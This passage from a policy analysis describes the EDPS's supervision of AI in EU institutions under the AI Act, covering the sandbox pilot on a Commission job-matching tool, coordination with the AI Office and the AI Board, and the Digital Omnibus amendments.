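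The pilot lacks the protection that a full sandbox could offer. This matters little under the AI Act until the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027, but an institution that joins the pilot still risks a data protection case over what it shows the AI Unit.

The EDPS set out four considerations for choosing cases:

- what the institutions want and need, based on the cases they propose
- how widespread or strategically important a use is across the institutions
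- how risky and novel it is
- whether other institutions could reuse the lessons.

These criteria favour difficult systems that many institutions share. They also leave the EDPS much discretion, because it does not say how it weighs them against each other.

### The job-matching application

The EDPS chose a job-matching application developed by the Commission. Cervera Navas announced the choice in May 2026 and wrote that he expected the application to have a "wide and significant impact" on candidates for EU jobs. It fits the criteria well because recruitment was one of the two areas where the inventory had found most of the potential high-risk uses, and the EDPS had listed job-matching systems among the mapping report's key takeaways. Many institutions also recruit permanent staff through the same selection office, EPSO.

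Cervera Navas gave no technical details. They became public on 15 June 2026, when the news site Euractiv reported on the Job Matching Application, which is almost certainly the same tool. According to Statewatch's *EU Commission grilled over its AI recruitment plans*, the consultancy Accenture developed it using a language model from the US company Anthropic, and it runs on Amazon's cloud. More than 170 000 people had applied that year for 1490 permanent administrator posts, about 114 for each. The Commission planned to test the tool on the first group of candidates that summer.

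The staff committee of the Court of Justice of the European Union objected in a letter of 2 July, *Use of artificial intelligence tools in recruitment procedures* (2026). The committee accepted that the institutions had to cope with growing numbers of applications, but argued that a system that ranks and recommends candidates may in practice decide the outcome even if a person formally takes the decision. It wanted the institutions to be able to understand, explain and monitor the criteria behind each assessment, and warned that the tool could reproduce biases in its data. Statewatch reports that the committee also complained that it had learned about the project only from the press.

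The committee's argument about ranking would make it harder for the Commission to claim the Article 6(3) exemption by presenting the tool as preparatory work for human recruiters. With 114 applicants for each vacancy, recruiters are unlikely to look closely at people the tool ranks near the bottom, so it would be hard to argue that the ranking has no material influence. The tool would probably also profile candidates, which rules out the exemption.

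The Commission did not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems before testing the tool on candidates in 2026. If it puts the tool into regular use before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it could have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, candidates would rely mainly on data protection law, the staff rules and general principles such as equal treatment. The pilot could help them indirectly if the EDPS persuaded the Commission to meet the Act's standards early.

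According to CADE's *European Commission considers European alternatives for recruitment platform*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission could also replace both the cloud service and the language model. The Commission plans to test European models. Switching to one would address some of the concerns about dependence on US companies, but it would make any tests already done less useful. Language models differ in their errors and biases, so the EDPS and the Commission would have to repeat much of their work on accuracy and discrimination with the new model.

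The EDPS does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, so it is unclear whether its advice changed the tool, or whether it gave that advice before the planned test on candidates. The EDPS also has not said how it would handle a complaint from a rejected candidate about a system it had helped to test.

### Whether the EDPS can run a full sandbox

Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that the pilot should also show whether the EDPS could offer a proper sandbox with its current "technical and human capabilities", and that the answer would come in the following months. He added that the institutions were so interested that the EDPS felt obliged to help set up sandboxes, although the law makes them optional.

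Recruitment notices suggest that the office was short of technical expertise. In July, the EDPS (2025) advertised for a senior data scientist whose first task would be to help run sandboxes from mid-2026. In February, the EDPS (2026) advertised for a specialist in generative AI who would also have a key role in the sandboxes. The AI Unit is small, and sandbox work takes a lot of staff time because experts have to examine a single system in detail. The EDPS hopes to make up for this by turning the lessons from each case into guidance that all institutions can use.

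A full sandbox would also have to follow common rules that the Commission was drafting in early 2026. In formal comments on the draft, issued on 6 March, the EDPS (2026) noted that the text referred to "national competent authorities" and "national legislation", which do not fit a sandbox for EU institutions. It asked the Commission to clarify that these terms also meant the EDPS and EU law. It mainly wanted to make explicit that an institution can appeal if the EDPS rejects its application. This would limit the EDPS's discretion, since it would have to be able to justify its choices under criteria as broad as those it used for the pilot.

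The EDPS made the comments as data protection authority, and several concern personal data. Article 59 of the Act lets sandbox participants reuse personal data to develop certain AI systems in the public interest, under strict conditions. The EDPS wanted the rules to state that any other system in a sandbox still needs a valid legal basis under data protection law. It also wanted each plan to specify the categories of personal data and the safeguards for the people concerned.

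The EDPS also commented on the draft's instruction to consider a project's "economic viability" when choosing cases, which it thought authorities might find "complex or even impossible" to assess. The EDPS suggested sandboxes for particular technologies as well as particular sectors, because what an authority learns about invented facts or bias in language models applies in many fields. The job-matching application would suit either kind, since other institutions could use the findings on its language model even if they never use AI to recruit staff.

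## Coordination with the AI Office and the AI Board

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, also prepares most of the guidance on how to apply the AI Act. Article 70(8) lets the EDPS issue its own guidance but requires it to take the Commission's guidance into account, "as appropriate". The Commission is also the largest institution the EDPS supervises, so the EDPS has to check the Commission's AI systems with the help of guidance the Commission wrote.

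The European Commission writes guidelines on the AI Act and also develops AI systems that the EDPS supervises. A national authority that checks a ministry rarely has this problem, because the ministry did not write the guidelines. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists about a dozen sets of guidelines in preparation, including one on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was also developing the job-matching application that the EDPS later chose for its sandbox pilot. As a developer, it would benefit from a broad reading of the exemptions from the high-risk category. There is no sign that it has written guidance to favour its own systems, and most of the guidance is aimed at companies.

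The EDPS does not have to follow the Commission's guidelines, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But an institution that had relied on them would have a good argument against a fine. In the Compass, the EDPS points out that its independence extends to supervising the Commission's own systems. It also promises regular coordination with the AI Office to avoid duplicating work, but does not explain what it would do if it disagreed with a guideline.

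### The AI Board and its subgroups

The EDPS's main formal channel for coordination is the AI Board, which has one representative per member state and advises on applying the Act. The EDPS is an observer, so it can attend and comment but not vote. The AI Office has no vote either, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda, which gives it more influence than the EDPS over what the Board discusses.

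The EDPS has a stronger position in the group of market surveillance authorities, where it is a full member. EU product safety law provides for "administrative cooperation groups", in which authorities compare cases and try to apply the rules consistently. A standing subgroup of the Board serves as this group for AI. The group is useful to the EDPS, a small office, because EU agencies and national ministries often buy the same software. If a national authority finds that a recruitment tool rejects too many older applicants, the EDPS can ask which EU institutions use it.

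The EDPS also joined several of the Board's specialised subgroups in 2024 and early 2025. The Compass mentions those on standards, high-risk systems under Annex III, prohibited practices and law enforcement. These subgroups match the EDPS's workload fairly well. For example, the standards will affect how many biometric systems it has to certify, and the law enforcement subgroup deals with questions that also arise at Europol.

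The EDPS uses these meetings partly to remind the other participants that its position is unusual, since texts written for national authorities can easily overlook it. It also passes on what it learns to the institutions, mainly through its network of AI correspondents. In October 2025 the AI Office briefed the correspondents directly, at a meeting the EDPS organised. Such briefings make institutions less likely to receive conflicting advice. They may also make it harder for the EDPS to depart from the Commission's interpretation once the institutions have started to use it.

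### Comments on guidelines and the code of practice

The EDPS also commented on the guidelines on prohibited practices and on drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, two of the main texts that the Commission and the AI Office were preparing.

The Commission published its guidelines on banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines affect the institutions directly because they explain terms that determine whether a practice is banned. The EDPS had already sent its letter about the bans, so the institutions had to start their checks with little more than the wording of the Act.

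Independent experts drafted the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with the AI Office's support to help companies meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code is indirectly relevant to the EU institutions because it includes a form for documenting a model, and some of that information is meant for organisations that build systems on the model. The EDPS's guidance on generative AI does not specify how much suppliers should disclose, so the code may give institutions a more definite set of information to request.

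The effect of the EDPS's comments is difficult to assess. The Compass states that the EDPS contributes legal and technical analysis to the subgroups and the Commission's public surveys, but does not report what the EDPS argued or whether the Commission agreed. The EDPS's opinions on draft laws are easier to assess because anyone can compare them with the final text.

These contacts are separate from those of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is easily confused with the EDPS. The EDPS is a member of the EDPB and provides its secretariat. The EDPB's task is to ensure that national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, and Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament that it has no role in enforcing the AI Act. It deals with the Commission on questions where the two laws overlap, and in early 2026 they were working on joint guidelines on those questions. The guidelines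 should also be useful to the EU institutions, because their own data protection rules are close to the GDPR.

### Example: GPT@EC

GPT@EC is an AI assistant that the Commission provides to its staff for tasks such as drafting and summarising. If it runs on an outside company's language model, supervision is divided as follows.

| What is supervised | Who is responsible for it | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
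| The underlying model | The company that developed it | AI Office |
| The assistant as an AI system | The Commission | EDPS, as market surveillance authority |
| Personal data in staff's prompts and the assistant's answers | The Commission | EDPS, as data protection authority |
| Personal data the company used to train the model | The company | National data protection authorities |

The company has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Commission is both provider and deployer of the assistant because it put the system into service under its own name and uses it. The Commission's duties under the Act are light as long as staff use the assistant for ordinary office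 work.

The division becomes harder to apply if, for example, a head of unit asks GPT@EC to rank job applicants. From December 2027 the EDPS could investigate whether the system met the requirements for high-risk uses, and it might need technical information about the model that only the company has. Under Article 75(3), a market surveillance authority that cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks such information can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office can compel the company to provide access, and has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

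This procedure makes sense when the system belongs to a private company. With GPT@EC, the EDPS would be investigating one part of the Commission and relying on another to obtain and select the evidence. The AI Office may have no wish to protect its colleagues, but the EDPS could not easily check whether the Office had passed on everything the investigation needed.

The Commission's role would be even more awkward if it trained a general-purpose model itself. The EDPS's mandate under the Act covers AI systems, while Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and makes no exception for models developed by EU institutions. If those rules applied to the model, the AI Office would have to supervise its own institution.

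The EDPS does not depend on the AI Office in the same way for data protection. It can investigate what happens to the personal data that staff enter into GPT@EC, whether or not the use is high-risk. It also supervises how the AI Office handles personal data, including any it receives while investigating a company.

### Systems shared with member states

In the Compass, the EDPS calls some high-risk systems "hybrid" because they involve both an EU institution and member states. In one arrangement, national authorities supply the data and an EU agency runs the system. The EDPS says these cases need legal clarification, which will affect how it supervises them.

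Suppose Europol runs a facial recognition tool, national police forces send it photographs, and one force arrests the wrong person because of a false match. The EDPS supervises Europol, and a national authority supervises the police force. The error could come from the tool, a poor photograph or an officer who trusted the result too much. Under the Act, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It is unclear whether the police force counts as a deployer if it only sends photographs and receives results.

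Neither authority could deal with the whole case, because the EDPS cannot fine a national police force and a national authority cannot order Europol to switch off its tool. Article 74(11) allows market surveillance authorities to propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several member states, with support from the AI Office. A joint investigation would help them gather evidence, but it would not settle who is responsible for which part of the system.

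Data protection law has a more developed arrangement for such cases. Under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, the EDPS and national authorities jointly supervise several shared databases and agencies through a committee attached to the EDPB. The AI Act has no equivalent. Some of that experience could carry over, because the Act requires member states to have data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same conditions, supervise high-risk AI in areas such as border management. In other areas, member states have organised supervision in different ways. Wiewiórowski attributed this mainly to the scope of the market they had to cover, and said many early commentators had read the choice of the EDPS as a hint to put data protection authorities in charge nationally as well.

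The EDPS will need an answer before the high-risk rules apply, because the EU's policing and border control agencies do much of their work with national authorities.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the AI Office the only authority for these systems and for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

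The Commission's main reason was coherence. It already supervised both the models and the platforms, so it made sense for the same body to supervise systems closely tied to them. It also expected member states to save money because they would no longer have to oversee these systems. It estimated that the AI Office would need 53 staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission.

EU institutions also use products of this kind, so the proposal could have narrowed the EDPS's mandate. The Commission tried to prevent this in recital 14, which kept the EDPS as the supervisor of AI systems that EU institutions provide or use, but the proposed Article 75 contained no such exception. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they are not binding and cannot override its articles.

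The Commission consulted the EDPB and the EDPS, which replied jointly on 20 January 2026. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they welcomed the recital but asked for the exception to appear in Article 75 too, for legal certainty and independent supervision. In the accompanying press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), Wiewiórowski said that the AI Office's role must not affect "the independent supervision" of the institutions' own use of AI.

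The Commission had never claimed that the AI Office should supervise the institutions, so the disagreement was fairly narrow. The request was still reasonable, because without a clear exception the Commission could later have argued that it was the only authority for some of its own AI systems.

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. They did not grant the request, and the exception for EU institutions appears only in recital 31 of the final law. Its absence from Article 75(1) is more noticeable because that article now lists other exceptions, including AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

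However, the European Parliament and Council made another change to the Commission's proposal that removes most of the overlap. They limited the AI Office's exclusive power to providers and to deployers that are also the provider or belong to the same group of companies. If an EU agency subscribes to ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the EDPS supervises the agency.

The main remaining case is an institution that develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it. Article 75(1) would then assign supervision of the system to the AI Office, while Article 74(9) would assign it to the EDPS. A court would probably follow the recital and choose the EDPS, but an exception in Article 75 would have removed the doubt.

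The EDPS may also need the AI Office to act when an institution uses a product with a fault that only the supplier can fix. The EDPB and the EDPS had warned that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office chose not to. The final law gives the AI Office four months to tell an authority whether it will take up a case, and to give reasons if it will not. But this deadline applies to requests made through a national contact point, which the EDPS does not have. The EDPS could instead use Article 75a(2), which lets any market surveillance authority ask the AI Office to assess a suspected breach but sets no deadline.

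The EDPB and the EDPS had more success with some of their other requests.

| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the final law provides |
|---|---|
| Keep the registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) | Registration stays, with less information |
| Keep the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI | A weaker duty to support staff's AI literacy, with no guaranteed level |
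| Allow the use of sensitive data to correct bias only where "strictly necessary" | Adopted |
| Involve data protection authorities in the AI Office's new EU-level sandbox | Largely adopted |
| Make the EDPB an observer on the AI Board | Not adopted |

Registration matters most for the EDPS's daily work. The Commission had wanted to reduce costs by abolishing the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt. It estimated that this would save at most 1485 companies EUR 100 each, or EUR 148 500 a year in total, which the EDPB and EDPS called negligible. The duty remains, but providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt, so the EDPS will have to request their full assessment if it doubts the claim.

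The EDPB and the EDPS also wanted a clear distinction between the AI Office's sandbox and any sandbox the EDPS sets up for the institutions. The final law covers the two sandboxes in separate paragraphs. It also specifies that references to "national competent authorities" in the Act's chapter on innovation mean the EDPS when they apply to the EDPS's sandbox. The EDPS had raised this point about the Commission's draft sandbox rules.
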